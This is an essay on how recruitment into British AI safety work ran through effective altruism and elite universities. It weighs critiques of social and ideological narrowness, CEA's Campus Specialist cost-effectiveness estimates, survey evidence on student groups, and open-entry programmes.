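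Working-class people are less likely to get jobs in British charities than in the public or private sector, according to EY Foundation research summarised in RNA News' *UK charities hiring staff with privilege not potential, report author warns*. Many of the smaller AI safety institutes are charities, so they may share this problem without EA having caused it. But this explanation doesn't apply to Google DeepMind and AISI, which are not charities and together employ a large part of the workforce.

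### Friends and manners

Hiring through acquaintances saves a small organisation time, but it limits the choice to people its staff have already met. These acquaintances can begin at school. The programmes Leaf and Non-Trivial report more than 1,500 individual referrals of alumni in a single year to organisations they consider high-impact. A student who did well on a puzzle test at 16 may therefore apply for a fellowship at 20 with an introduction from people who have followed her progress since school. If the programmes chose well, the employer gains a good candidate, but an equally good candidate who first heard of AI safety at 20 has no such introduction.

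An employer who ignores where applicants studied can still have a narrow field of applicants if most of them heard of the vacancy from a friend. Some EA employers say that they ignore credentials, and one research organisation told critics that it neither collects nor scores information about applicants' universities. Defenders add that a fair number of alignment researchers have no postgraduate degree, and that someone could build the skills through independent work on a grant without going to university. That makes AI safety more open than most academic departments, but a school leaver can get such a grant only if she knows that the fund exists and what its assessors look for.

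The movement's vocabulary and style of argument are also a barrier. According to Cherwell, participants at the Oxford summer school picked up terms such as "cause prioritisation", "diminishing marginal utility" and "expected value", and a way of making decisions that went with them. The writer thinks this private language is one reason why outsiders compare the movement to a cult. Every technical field has jargon, and "expected value" is a useful idea with a precise meaning, but the critics are concerned with who finds these discussions easy. A student who has spent two years defending odd conclusions to a don in tutorials has practised what an EA discussion rewards. An equally clever student without that practice may sound unsure, and people often mistake hesitation for lack of ability.

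The social setting probably mattered too. Oxford Clarion's *The life and death of Oxford’s ‘effective altruism’ dream* makes fun of Wytham Abbey, the manor house near Oxford that an EA charity acquired for events, and the argument that grand surroundings pay for themselves in donations. The house may well have impressed donors, but it would have felt more familiar to a student who already dined in a college hall than to one from a further education college.

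*Being inclusive* describes people who feel "average" and lose heart when they try to move from moderate to deep involvement. If this is common, counting who applies for jobs would miss much of the exclusion, because these people never apply. Feeling average is not the same as being working class, since a privately educated man can also feel average among Olympiad medallists.

The internet has probably weakened these barriers only in part. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* lists web forums and online career advice among the main ways the field's ideas spread, and both are free. A sixth-former in Sunderland can learn the vocabulary from them as well as one in Oxford can, but she is less likely to meet researchers over dinner, and she cannot learn from a forum how to talk to them there.

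### Recruits who recruit

The last part of the charge is that early members recruited people like themselves, who then did the same. There are several small examples from Leaf. Its former participants lead discussion groups for the next intake, and one of them made a TikTok video that drew 100,000 views and helped to multiply applications. Some alumni of Leaf and Non-Trivial now start or lead EA and AI safety groups at their universities.

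Defenders call the movement's make-up a founder effect, a result of who happened to be there at the start, and they expect it to fade. Whether it fades depends on who does the recruiting. In a made-up example, a group is 80 per cent Oxbridge and each intake recruits the next. Oxbridge members find 80 per cent of their recruits at Oxbridge, and everyone else finds 20 per cent of theirs there. If all members recruit equally, the Oxbridge share falls to 68 per cent in the next intake and 61 per cent in the one after, and eventually settles at half. If members from elsewhere recruit only half as many people each, perhaps because fewer of them get paid organising jobs, the share never falls below about 69 per cent. The example suggests that the founder effect will fade on its own only if newcomers from other places stay and get to recruit as much as anyone else.

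Defenders have some grounds for optimism about sex and ethnicity. One has the impression that university groups are more mixed than the wider movement, because a stall at a freshers' fair reaches a broader range of people than a blog about probability does. Leaf's 2022 intake fits that impression, as does the female share of newer members in the EA Surveys, though that share has risen slowly. But a more mixed Cambridge group would still be educationally exclusive, because its members would still be people who got into Cambridge.

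## The case that recruitment selected for agreement

EA groups could recruit evenly from every school and university in Britain and still produce people who think alike, if everyone who disagreed left. Some critics consider this uniformity a worse fault than social exclusiveness, because if everyone in the field shares a mistaken assumption, there may be nobody to notice it.

### Cremer on value alignment

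Carla Zoe Cremer set out a detailed version of this charge in 2020, after about five years in and around the movement. She wrote about value alignment, meaning how far a recruit shares EA's aims and assumptions, not the alignment of AI systems. In her account, the harm can occur without anyone behaving badly.

Effective altruists want to do as much good as possible with each pound and hour. Hiring people who already agree about aims and methods saves time and money, so an efficient employer prefers them. Cremer accepted that this works in the short run, since people would get little done if they had to keep defending the scientific method to their colleagues.

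But it is unclear what these colleagues are supposed to agree on. Cremer looked for a definition of "value-aligned" in the public writing of EA organisations and found none, although CEA had warned that less aligned people might come to dominate the movement. The term could mean supporting EA, sharing a worldview or working on whichever problems EA ranked highest. An employer with such a vague test can easily end up hiring whoever seems familiar. One of Cremer's readers thought the meaning had narrowed over the years, from sincerely wanting to work out how to do good to believing that human extinction matters most.

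People who agree about their stated aims often share unstated assumptions as well. They hold some of these without knowing it, and have never examined others that they know to be optional. Cremer's examples included faith in technological fixes and in the usefulness of intelligence for solving almost any problem. Members of a like-minded group have little reason to raise these assumptions, and a newcomer who does may seem not to have understood. Cremer thought that EA's admiration for cleverness made this worse. A member puzzled by a leader's decision could not be sure whether she disagreed or had missed something, and she risked looking slow if she spoke up.

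A wrong assumption then survives, because correcting it takes someone who objects and someone influential who listens. Suppose, for illustration, that one able applicant in ten would spot a particular mistake. A team of ten chosen without regard to opinion would have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one such person. If selection for agreement cut the proportion to one in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Outsiders could still point out the mistake, but Cremer thought that members trusted each other's judgement above that of academic experts and so dismissed outside criticism too quickly. Meanwhile, the leaders keep choosing new staff and grant recipients.

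Cremer acknowledged that she had little data. Her best figures were on moral philosophy. Consequentialism was more than three times as common among respondents to the 2019 EA Survey as among professional philosophers, 23 per cent of whom favoured it. That is a large gap, though a movement devoted to getting good results will naturally attract people who judge acts by their results. She relied on her own experience for most of the rest of her argument, and she asked the movement to find out how much its members agreed and how much agreement was useful.

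Some readers defended the agreement. One argued that preventing extinction is good on almost any moral theory, so longtermists resemble an interest group speaking up for future people, and an interest group can put efficiency first. This is a fair defence of a shared goal, but it does little to justify shared methods, because people who all want to prevent extinction could all be wrong about whether to make AI safer or stop building it. Another reader thought a young movement should start out uniform and allow more disagreement later, since a vague movement struggles to attract talent or settle on anything. That may well be right about the early years, but if Cremer is right, the people who would have to allow that disagreement got their jobs partly by agreeing.

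### *Democratising Risk* and its reception

Cremer then turned to the study of existential risk, a field she described in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". She and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published their criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021).

The paper examines what Cremer and Kemp call the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the field's original and most influential one. Its followers worry about losing humanity's future potential, which they usually think requires continued technological progress. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not see a future without industry as a disaster. One critic replied that almost half of all children might die in such a future, which he found abhorrent. He has a strong point, but this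 is an argument about values, and a more varied field would probably have had it sooner.

In their other main example, which bears directly on AI, they complained that leading texts treated stopping a dangerous technology as extremely difficult, undesirable or impossible. Researchers preferred "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down harmful ones. Cremer and Kemp, who both called themselves longtermists, asked for evidence that this would work better than a ban.

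Little more than a year later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). Cremer and Kemp had identified an assumption that deserved a challenge, but the institute, which Cremer had listed among EA's central organisations, also challenged it fairly quickly. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Cremer's theory, in which a like-minded movement cannot correct itself.

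Cremer and Kemp's paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen as likely sceptics. They describe publishing it as miserable and report losing sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors. Some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that EA funders would take offence and stop supporting the authors or their institutions. According to Cremer and Kemp, the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA. Other effective altruists thanked them privately but did not want their names connected with the argument.

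Funders denied they would retaliate. A commenter wrote that whoever had issued the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy, the head of EA Funds said it wanted to pay for critiques of popular EA ideas, and William MacAskill offered to help find money for them. Cremer and Kemp had said they did not know whether the fears were justified. But people may keep quiet even if their fears are mistaken, and a researcher whose grant runs out in six months may decide not to risk offending a funder.

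Later critics argued that evidence of this chilling effect is hard to find, because nobody can count the papers that researchers were too nervous to write. They are right, but this also makes the claim very hard to disprove. An anonymous survey asking researchers what they had held back, and why, would be better evidence than either side has produced.

Some of the hostility may have had more ordinary causes. Several readers thought the paper tried to cover too much and skipped obvious counterarguments. Others said it misrepresented Nick Bostrom, who had discussed mass surveillance as a possible last resort in a hypothetical world where technology makes devastation very likely. One commenter later noted that the paper originally had a third author, who had publicly called longtermism dangerous, and thought this might explain why some reviewers took the draft as an attack. Committed effective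 altruists may have disliked the paper out of loyalty, or because they knew best which arguments it had left out.

### How the field spreads and checks its ideas

Cremer described pressures on individuals. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the AI safety community keeps itself going, in a 2024 study that came out of work at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. They analysed four kinds of activity: online community building (web forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

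Each of these can pass on assumptions as well as information. Career advisers tell newcomers which problems matter, and newcomers learn on the forums which arguments win approval. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive make some research seem urgent and some a waste of time. Later papers reflect these priorities, and the sponsor of a prize chooses the question and the judges. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the activities reinforce one another and that the community's moral convictions have fused with its claims to knowledge. Because members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas also reach people who have never visited the forums. Those ideas have remained influential despite public criticism.

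The study explains how agreement could sustain itself, but it does not show that the ideas are wrong. Economists also have career advisers, favourite journals and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so they cannot say whether AI safety is unusually closed.

The forums are the clearest example of a filter. On LessWrong, where many alignment researchers discuss their work, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution and users vote posts up or down, according to *From paperclips to bombs*. The site's more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have gained the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. These rules keep out a lot of rubbish, but they also mean that someone who rejects the community's premises has to impress people who hold them.

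Transformer argues that AI safety researchers escaped the delays of academic publishing but also lost some of its checks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the publication that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they also said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

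That answer is almost exactly what Cremer feared. Transformer gives examples of the harm this may do. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, keep rediscovering methods that already exist. Another group of researchers warned that work on "scheming" by AI systems came mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon and might therefore read too much into a model's odd behaviour. But a shared enthusiasm can fade, and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

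Outside checking of alignment research may also be rare. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (an attempt by others to make a system fail) of its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded this small pilot sample alone and had no comparison sample from the rest of AI research, so it would be rash to blame EA for the lack of checking.

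Academic review can also reward conformity. Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure at Open Philanthropy, says his colleague David Roodman re-examined the research on imprisonment and crime, found fatal flaws in about half of the best studies, and concluded that modest cuts in imprisonment would probably not affect crime. Journal after journal rejected the review, which Karnofsky attributes to its lack of a new method. Some effective altruists likewise expect reviewers who don't care about the distant future to reject work on it for that reason alone. They may be right, but they could still ask outsiders to check a paper's technical claims and ignore the outsiders' views on its importance.

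### What AI ethics researchers object to

AI ethics is a neighbouring field that studies harms such as biased policing software and unfair automated hiring. Bristow and colleagues collected the complaints that AI ethics and alignment researchers make about each other, which they regarded as stereotypes and wanted to debunk. The stereotype of alignment researchers is that they are mostly highly educated, secular white men from fairly affluent backgrounds, who claim to speak for humanity but overlook harms that rarely happen to people like them. On this view, they naturally worry about human extinction because it is one of the few AI disasters that would affect them.

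The argument here is that social narrowness causes ideological narrowness. Bristow and colleagues allow that differences in background and privilege may explain some of the difference in values, but they don't claim to have measured this effect. They think the dispute comes partly from a disagreement about facts. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while AI ethics researchers consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Anyone who expected such agents would have as much reason to work on the problem, whatever their social background.

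Despite their quarrels, both groups also think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same regulations. Alignment researchers, in turn, complain that critics call them alarmist or religious instead of answering their arguments. If the complaint is fair, AI ethics also selects for agreement, and a student who took the risk of extinction seriously might feel out of place there.

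### Disagreement inside the field

A field that formed around the danger of uncontrollable AI will consist mostly of people who believe in the danger, just as almost everyone who studies earthquakes thinks that earthquakes are worth studying. Shared belief in the danger is therefore weak evidence that anyone excluded dissenters.

The comparison slightly favours AI safety, because nobody disputes that earthquakes happen. Part of the field's uniformity comes from how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety. They argue that the field's own researchers and organisations often talk in ways that conflict with this view. If the simple view prevailed, people who study biased hiring software would count as AI safety researchers, and the field would become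 more varied without anyone changing their mind. The definition also has practical effects, because it influences who gets grants.

Effective altruists do disagree about AI, and they argue fiercely about timelines, the number of years before AI can do most of what people do. The first video on a new 80,000 Hours channel was about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which very powerful AI arrives within a few years. One member of the movement complained that *AI 2027* put made-up numbers into a simple model and presented the result as a forecast. A detailed technical attack on AI timeline models was also among the most popular posts on the movement's forum.

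They are also divided over slowing AI down. One member has defended value alignment on the grounds that if he wants to stop AI progress and a colleague thinks stopping it would be bad, the two will struggle to achieve anything together. That is sensible for a team, but an organisation that took his advice would hire people on one side of an open question, and the movement as a whole would stay varied only if other organisations hired from the other side.

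People who fear AI also disagree about whether to work for the companies building it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger supported his comments and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent, but he was still working at Anthropic when Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* described the episode. Prospect does not say whether either man is an effective altruist.

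Such disputes can also increase the pressure to agree. After three people from one forecasting organisation became involved in a startup, a member wrote that organisations like it would need to hire researchers more carefully. An employer might reasonably worry about losing staff or confidential knowledge to a company whose aims it opposes. But if it questions applicants about their views on AI companies, it will turn away some honest dissenters too.

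Much of this disagreement is consistent with Cremer's theory. She said that EA welcomed arguments about details but had more trouble with arguments about its foundations. Two people who disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive in 2030 or 2045 may both assume that problems should be ranked by expected value and that reducing extinction risk belongs near the top. The dispute about slowing down goes deeper because it concerns an assumption that Cremer and Kemp had attacked. So the field is less uniform than its harshest critics say, but the best evidence of open argument comes from questions that only make sense to people who already accept the main premise.

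The funding part of the charge is also weaker than it was in 2021. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as AISI and similar bodies turned a "one-donor field" into an increasingly governmental one. A researcher who quarrels with an EA funder can now apply elsewhere. Civil servants don't need their grant recipients to be longtermists, though they will have their own preferences and some of their advisers may have come through EA.

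### The filter was EA

Oxford and Cambridge do not teach a single view of AI. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *AI's existential crisis* (2026) that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from AI companies that warn their own products threaten humanity. In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, also writing from Oxford, doubt that disaster is inevitable. They warn that trying to control a technology that has already escaped its owners' control can make it more dangerous. Kemp was working at a Cambridge institute devoted to existential risk when he attacked the field's methods.

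The same outlook is common in groups that no university selects. LessWrong is open to people without degrees, yet *From paperclips to bombs* reports that 63.9 per cent of its users favour consequentialist ethics and 67.1 per cent are atheists. Most effective altruists did not go to Oxford or Cambridge either, and they agree about moral philosophy far more than philosophers do. Oxbridge admissions can hardly have produced that agreement. Some people already held these views when they joined, while others probably adopted them in reading groups.

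Where people studied still affected whether they encountered the EA filter, because the Centre for Effective Altruism concentrated its support on a few universities. An Oxford undergraduate in 2015 could attend lectures by critics of longtermism without hearing from them about jobs in AI safety, because the people offering introductions, grants and office space were mostly effective altruists.

The evidence for treating the two filters as separate is good but incomplete. Professors' views are a poor guide to those of undergraduates, and an Oxbridge education might encourage habits, such as confidence in abstract argument, that make EA more appealing. To measure each filter's effect, someone would have to ask AI safety researchers where they studied, how they entered the field and what they believe, then compare Oxbridge graduates who came through EA with those who did not.

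## The case that recruiting at top universities was efficient

Someone can accept most of these complaints about the EA route and still think it was efficient. CEA made the case for recruiting at top universities in late 2021, when it advertised for "Campus Specialists", full-time staff who would build up effective altruism groups there. CEA wrote the post to attract applicants, so it was enthusiastic, but it also included a calculation that anyone can check.

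### Talent, influence and timing

CEA wanted talented, ambitious and altruistic people, and thought that hundreds of thousands of them were at the world's top universities. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for building the movement, told CEA that these universities might be the "single best overall situation for EA outreach/recruitment that exists in the world". She mentioned both the extremely gifted people there and those who would become very influential.

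The argument from influence works even if Oxbridge admissions are unfair. If Oxford students were no abler than students at Leeds but much more likely to end up running government departments, a movement that wants to change government policy should still recruit at Oxford. Joris P, who ran CEA's university groups team, took roughly this view in 2024. He believed that most of the talented people the movement wanted were not at the top few universities. He still wanted to reach the students who were, because they had outsized opportunities to shape the world, though it saddened him that such a small part of the population had them.

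One effective altruist objected that this means accepting inequality instead of trying to reduce it. Another replied that the problem of helping less privileged American students is neither neglected nor cheap to solve, so the movement should work on it only where doing so helps with other problems. For jobs in alignment research, however, ability matters much more than future influence, so the defence does depend on top universities having more talent.

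CEA's other main argument was that students are still deciding what they care about, and that most people never again consider so many careers. The people in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had first heard of EA or related ideas at an average age of 20, which seems to fit. But Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that when he asked them the best age to have heard, the average answer was 16. That supports programmes like Leaf more than stalls at freshers' fairs. British students also choose their subject before they arrive, so a group at LSE will struggle to turn an economist into a machine-learning engineer, though it might interest her in AI governance.

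### A few people who matter most

Many effective altruists think a small number of people do most of the good, so a recruiter should care less about the average student than about the chance of finding an exceptional one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one student in 1,000 at Cambridge and one in 5,000 elsewhere would do a hundred times as much good as a typical recruit. An organiser who gets to know 200 students a year would expect to meet one every five years at Cambridge and one every 25 years elsewhere. A small team cannot visit all the other universities, even though together they may have more such students.

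Readers of CEA's post argued about this using Nobel prizes. One pointed out that about a third of the prizes had gone to people whose first degrees came from outside the world's top 100 universities. Another replied that the other two-thirds had come from 100 universities out of some 30,000. The second point matters more to a recruiter with enough staff for 20 campuses. But laureates usually took their degrees decades ago, and good laboratories and well-placed supervisors helped them too.

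There is less evidence about exceptional people in AI safety. Open Philanthropy and its advisers gave each of the 217 people in its survey a numerical weight, their best guess at how much good that person's career would do. According to Rose, most got less than 100 and a few got far more. The weights show that the funder believed a few people mattered most, but not that it was right. Rose said that they would already have changed some weights substantially if they had repeated the exercise.

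The weights also don't show that the most valuable people in the group came disproportionately from famous universities. Open Philanthropy found that people who had studied at a top-15 university made up about the same share of the group by weight as by number. This comparison could hide a real difference if researchers from less famous universities had to be unusually impressive to get an invitation.

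### How CEA chose its universities

CEA chose its focus universities mainly by their record of producing influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to world rankings, the growing influence of certain regions, and the quality of each group and its leaders. It listed 16 universities, which had 19 groups between them. Three were British (Oxford, Cambridge and LSE), twelve were in the United States, and the other was the University of Hong Kong.

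These criteria are better suited to finding future ministers and donors than alignment researchers. CEA's list left out Imperial College London and Edinburgh, both strong in computing, but included LSE, which specialises in social science. One reader of CEA's post similarly argued that a university's overall reputation can hide large differences between its departments. But CEA was recruiting for every cause the movement cared about, including global poverty, so it had reasons to choose a broader list than an AI institute would.

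The groups team also supported groups elsewhere. Focus universities received about half of its attention and less than half of its grant money. Even so, those 16 universities got about as much of the team's time as all the other groups in the world.

### The $80 million sum

CEA thought that a very good Campus Specialist would help about ten people a year into highly effective careers, slightly more than the eight to ten it credited to its best campuses at the time. It assumed that each recruit would create $2 million of additional value a year for 40 years, discounted future value by 20 per cent a year, and concluded that each year's ten recruits were worth around $80 million. The $2 million is an estimate, in dollars, of the good that a person's work does, not a salary or a donation. It is in line with a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours that someone in one of the most effective jobs creates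 millions of dollars of value a year.

At a 20 per cent discount rate, $2 million of value a year from now is worth $1.67 million today ($2 million divided by 1.2). The same amount in two years is worth $1.39 million, and so on. Over 40 years, one recruit is worth:

$2 million × (1 − 1.2⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.2 ≈ $10 million

Ten recruits are therefore worth about $100 million if they start straight away. If they start a year later, the total falls to about $83 million, close to CEA's figure.

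The 40-year span hardly matters, because 84 per cent of the value comes from the first ten years. A slow start matters much more. If recruits need five years to finish their degrees and train as researchers, the $100 million falls to $40 million. Rose thought people often took two to four years after first hearing about EA to become involved enough for his advisers to recommend them, so a one-year delay looks optimistic for a second-year undergraduate. But the discount rate makes the estimate more cautious. At 5 per cent, ten recruits who started straight away would be worth $343 million.

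CEA admitted that its total was too high because some recruits would have entered this work without a Campus Specialist, and it expected the correction to reduce the figure several-fold. If eight of the ten would have come anyway, and just as soon, the $80 million falls to $16 million. That is still far more than a specialist's starting salary, which was between £42,200 and £46,300 for a British graduate with no work experience.

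A group may also lead people who would have entered the field anyway to enter it sooner. Early work gets so much weight in the calculation that starting a career two years earlier is worth about 31 per cent of the whole career. By this estimate, an organiser who only got ten people to start two years earlier would still create about $25 million of value. A sceptic might reasonably take this as a sign that the method overestimates the value of organising.

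The $2 million figure is the least reliable number. The table shows how much the answer depends on it and on the share of recruits who would not have come otherwise.

| Value of a recruit's work per year | All ten due to the group | Five of ten | Two of ten | One of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $80m | $40m | $16m | $8m |
| $200,000 | $8m | $4m | $1.6m | $0.8m |
| $50,000 | $2m | $1m | $0.4m | $0.2m |

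These totals have to cover all of a group's costs, which could be much more than one salary. A manager on CEA's programme said that one group was already looking to spend about $1 million a year. He was fairly confident that CEA would fund $3 million a year at a single university by 2025 if an organiser had a good use for it. At CEA's own value for a recruit, even the larger budget is worth funding when only one recruit in ten is due to the group. If a recruit's work is worth $200,000 a year and two in ten are due to the group, only the smaller budget is worth funding.

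*We need more discussion and clarity on how university groups* makes much the same criticism, that an organiser's value depends on what each recruit is worth and how many would not have joined otherwise. It also questions whether good data support the claims. One estimate it discusses, from 80,000 Hours, is that doubling the $10 million to $100 million a year spent on community building would take the movement about a tenth of the way to its full potential. Reaching that potential might cut existential risk by between 1 and 10 per cent. Because the figures for spending and impact each span a factor of ten, 80,000 Hours can hardly say what one recruit in Cambridge is worth.

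CEA's sum also left out recruits who do harm. If a few people account for most of the good, a few could also account for most of the damage, and a brilliant student who went on to speed up dangerous AI would count as a large negative number. Timing was a further problem for AI in particular. CEA warned applicants that anyone who expected a pivotal moment within five to ten years might think students would start work too late to help.

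### What four groups achieved

The best evidence for the defence comes from Open Philanthropy's survey, in which respondents rated how much 34 organisations, pieces of writing and places for discussion had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1 impact point if it had slightly helped a respondent, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot. It subtracted the same numbers for influences that had hindered people. Respondents could give the top rating to only three influences. In the weighted version, Open Philanthropy multiplied each rating by its guess at the value of the respondent's career, so a student group got more credit for helping someone whom the funder rated highly.

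For student and local groups, the analysts also read what people had written to work out which group each person meant, and identified 66 groups. This table uses the shares Open Philanthropy published. The second, third and fourth rows were calculated by subtraction from its totals.

| Groups | Share of groups' impact points | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |
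| The other 11 universities in the top 15 | 12% | 8% |
| All other universities | 8% | 15% |
| Groups outside universities | 36% | 24% |

Of the many universities with groups, the four in the first row earned about half of all the credit. Their share rose when the people the funder favoured most counted for more, as defenders of recruiting at top universities would expect. The other 11 top universities, in the second row, earned little between them, and their share fell with weighting, which is hard to explain if prestige produced the result. Universities outside the top 15 did better than those 11 on the weighted measure, although there are far more of them and about 4 of their 15 percentage points come from Berkeley, which narrowly missed some versions of the list.

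Rose drew the hopeful conclusion that groups at places such as Princeton and MIT could have achieved much more. MIT's results could also support the opposite conclusion, that such groups made little difference. According to Open Philanthropy, MIT undergraduates were about twice as likely as those at Oxford or Cambridge to be among the 217, although MIT had no group to match theirs. Able students at MIT apparently found other ways into the field, and some of the people who credited the Oxford and Cambridge groups might have found other ways too.

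Student groups, local groups and online forums also received only 10 to 20 per cent, together, of the credit that respondents gave to the 34 influences. The four leading groups therefore received at most about a tenth of it, while organisations such as 80,000 Hours received most of the rest. But when respondents named the most important influences on their lives without a list, they named EA groups more often than any of the other 33. Open Philanthropy suspected that a list makes people give credit to organisations they like, so the unprompted answers deserve at least as much attention.

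### Problems with the evidence

Open Philanthropy invited people it already thought promising, so the survey partly measures which groups' members the funder happened to know. Some of the advisers who suggested names worked for organisations that respondents were rating. Zabel, whom CEA quoted on the value of top universities, helped choose among those names. None of this suggests that anyone cheated.

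The leading groups also had more time to influence the people Open Philanthropy surveyed. As it acknowledged, some groups at other top universities began only in 2016 or later. Many respondents had founded or run the groups they said had helped them. Starting a group may well deepen an undergraduate's commitment, but those who do so would probably have stayed involved anyway.

Critics can also say that these groups did well because they had more money and staff. By January 2022, Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford had full-time organisers, whom CEA asked to rate 21 kinds of support, including retreats, calls with advisers and grants. Comparing those groups' later results with a volunteer group's is therefore partly a comparison of budgets. Money explains the 2020 survey less well, because Stanford's group was among the four leaders even though it had collapsed in 2016, when its members graduated,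 and had only one active member for a few years. Oxford's students had a different advantage that did not appear in their group's budget, since they could meet professional effective altruists in the same city.

CEA used the collapse of Stanford's group as an argument for paid staff. The 2015 group had included several people who became prominent in the movement, and CEA thought the movement had probably lost a few more like them during the quiet years. That is plausible, but CEA did not count how many Stanford students from those years found the movement another way. It also conceded that the missing people were probably doing good work elsewhere.

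A survey of successful people cannot show how many students a group put off. CEA made the same mistake when it listed former organisers with good jobs as evidence that organising a group was good for a person's career. A reader objected that a large share of committed effective altruists had organised groups, so a list of successful ones proves little. CEA agreed that it should have been more careful. To judge a group, someone would need to know how many students it approached, how many it put off, and how similar students fared at a university without one.

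### After the Campus Specialists

CEA ended the Campus Specialist programme in 2022, within a year of launching it. It said it had tried to support too many kinds of group at once, and that organisers at focus universities found its help somewhat less valuable than what others offered. It also worried that its presence discouraged other organisations from experimenting. Open Philanthropy took over the funding. CEA described the change as "not a signal about impact" and still thought that work at these universities could do a great deal of good. The programme ended before its recruits could have done much, so it provides no evidence for or against the $80 million estimate.

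Later estimates of the cost of a recruit are rough. One effective altruist defended spending $5,000 on dinners for a student group by supposing a 2 per cent chance that the dinners would cause one extra career change. That comes to $250,000 per career change, or $750,000 if the recruit, the organisers and the funder each deserve a third of the credit. The writer thought this was still clearly worthwhile at top universities, but added that groups often just speed up a change that would have happened anyway.

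A model built for an American AI safety charity measured extra research instead of recruits. It estimated that a $350,000 student group at a top university would produce the equivalent of 50 additional years of research, at $7,000 per year. One year of outstanding work on an important problem could count as more than 80 of these years. Paying an exceptional scientist to move into safety research for a year cost about $6,000 per equivalent year, while the Atlas Fellowship for school pupils cost about $209,000. The student group did well because it reached many people for the money and included doctoral students. The modellers did not compare it with a group at a less famous university, and they warned that reasonable disagreement about the value of different research could change the results a thousandfold.

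Better cost-effectiveness estimates would require more complete data. *Cost-effectiveness of the introductory EA program and 80,000* praises CEA for publishing so much about the benefits of its programmes, but asks for several years of spending figures, and for data on both costs and benefits from university groups. 80,000 Hours has published information on its costs and benefits since 2011, although there is little for the early years.

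AI safety groups have since spread on far smaller budgets than CEA had imagined for a single campus. Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, says that in its first year it helped a network of university groups grow from a few dozen to nearly 100, with a little over $1.4 million in grants. That is roughly $14,000 a group. Open Philanthropy later gave Kairos responsibility for funding most university AI safety groups. If cheap groups find good researchers nearly as often as expensive ones do, that strengthens the case for recruiting students but greatly weakens the case for spending millions at one university.

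Cambridge is the best British example of efficient recruiting at a top university. When CEA returned to top universities in 2024, it named the 2021 Cambridge group as one of two that the new pilot groups should match. BlueDot Impact also grew out of Cambridge in 2021, so some of the effort concentrated there helped people with no connection to the university.

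## How entry was widened, and for whom

Reformers want to keep the field's aims but open more ways into it. They agree with defenders of the EA route that AI safety needs many more able people, but most such people will never study at Oxford or Cambridge or hear about the field from a friend. Their main tool is the open-entry programme, a course, fellowship or job that anyone may apply for without belonging to EA or attending a particular university. These programmes have done a lot to lower the barriers of distance and money, but less to reduce the preference for applicants whom the field already knows or who already agree with it.

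### Diversity work inside EA

The first attempts came from within the movement. In 2017, when about 70 per cent of effective altruists were men, one member published a long list of remedies for EA organisations, including hiring a diversity officer, promoting more women to manage teams, avoiding jargon with newcomers and judging job applicants on trial projects. The writer had met capable people who wanted to do as much good as possible but left, or never joined, because they disliked the culture. The proposals were tentative because the writer thought the evidence on how to reduce prejudice was weak. Whatever the movement adopted, the share of men had barely changed by the 2024 EA Survey.

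Members disagree about the efforts that followed. EA Global has held meetups for "socioeconomic diversity", and one white man was surprised that being the first in his family to go to college made him count as diverse. He also complained that some effective altruists thought his after-school programme was a waste of time because it was not for the highest achievers. Another member replied that they might think other projects do more good, which is different from wanting to keep people out. That reply is fair for one programme, but if funders make the same judgement about every programme for ordinary pupils, few of those pupils will hear of EA.

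A South African organiser described a choice between "global EA", which spreads the movement's ideas as widely as possible, and "narrow EA", which looks for people with unusual influence or promise. The organiser had reluctantly come to favour narrow EA, partly because flying someone to a conference from South Africa or India often costs about four times as much as bringing a local. Others answered that recruits in poorer countries cost less to find and know things that Londoners don't. One of them wanted to keep Oxford as a priority but put Delhi and Nairobi ahead of Durham, Edinburgh, Sussex and Bristol. Following this advice would make the movement far more international but leave its British members mostly from Oxbridge.

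### Distance

Free online courses removed the need to live near an active group. BlueDot Impact's first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022. The organisation lists Google DeepMind and AISI among its alumni's employers, but does not say how many alumni work there or where they studied.

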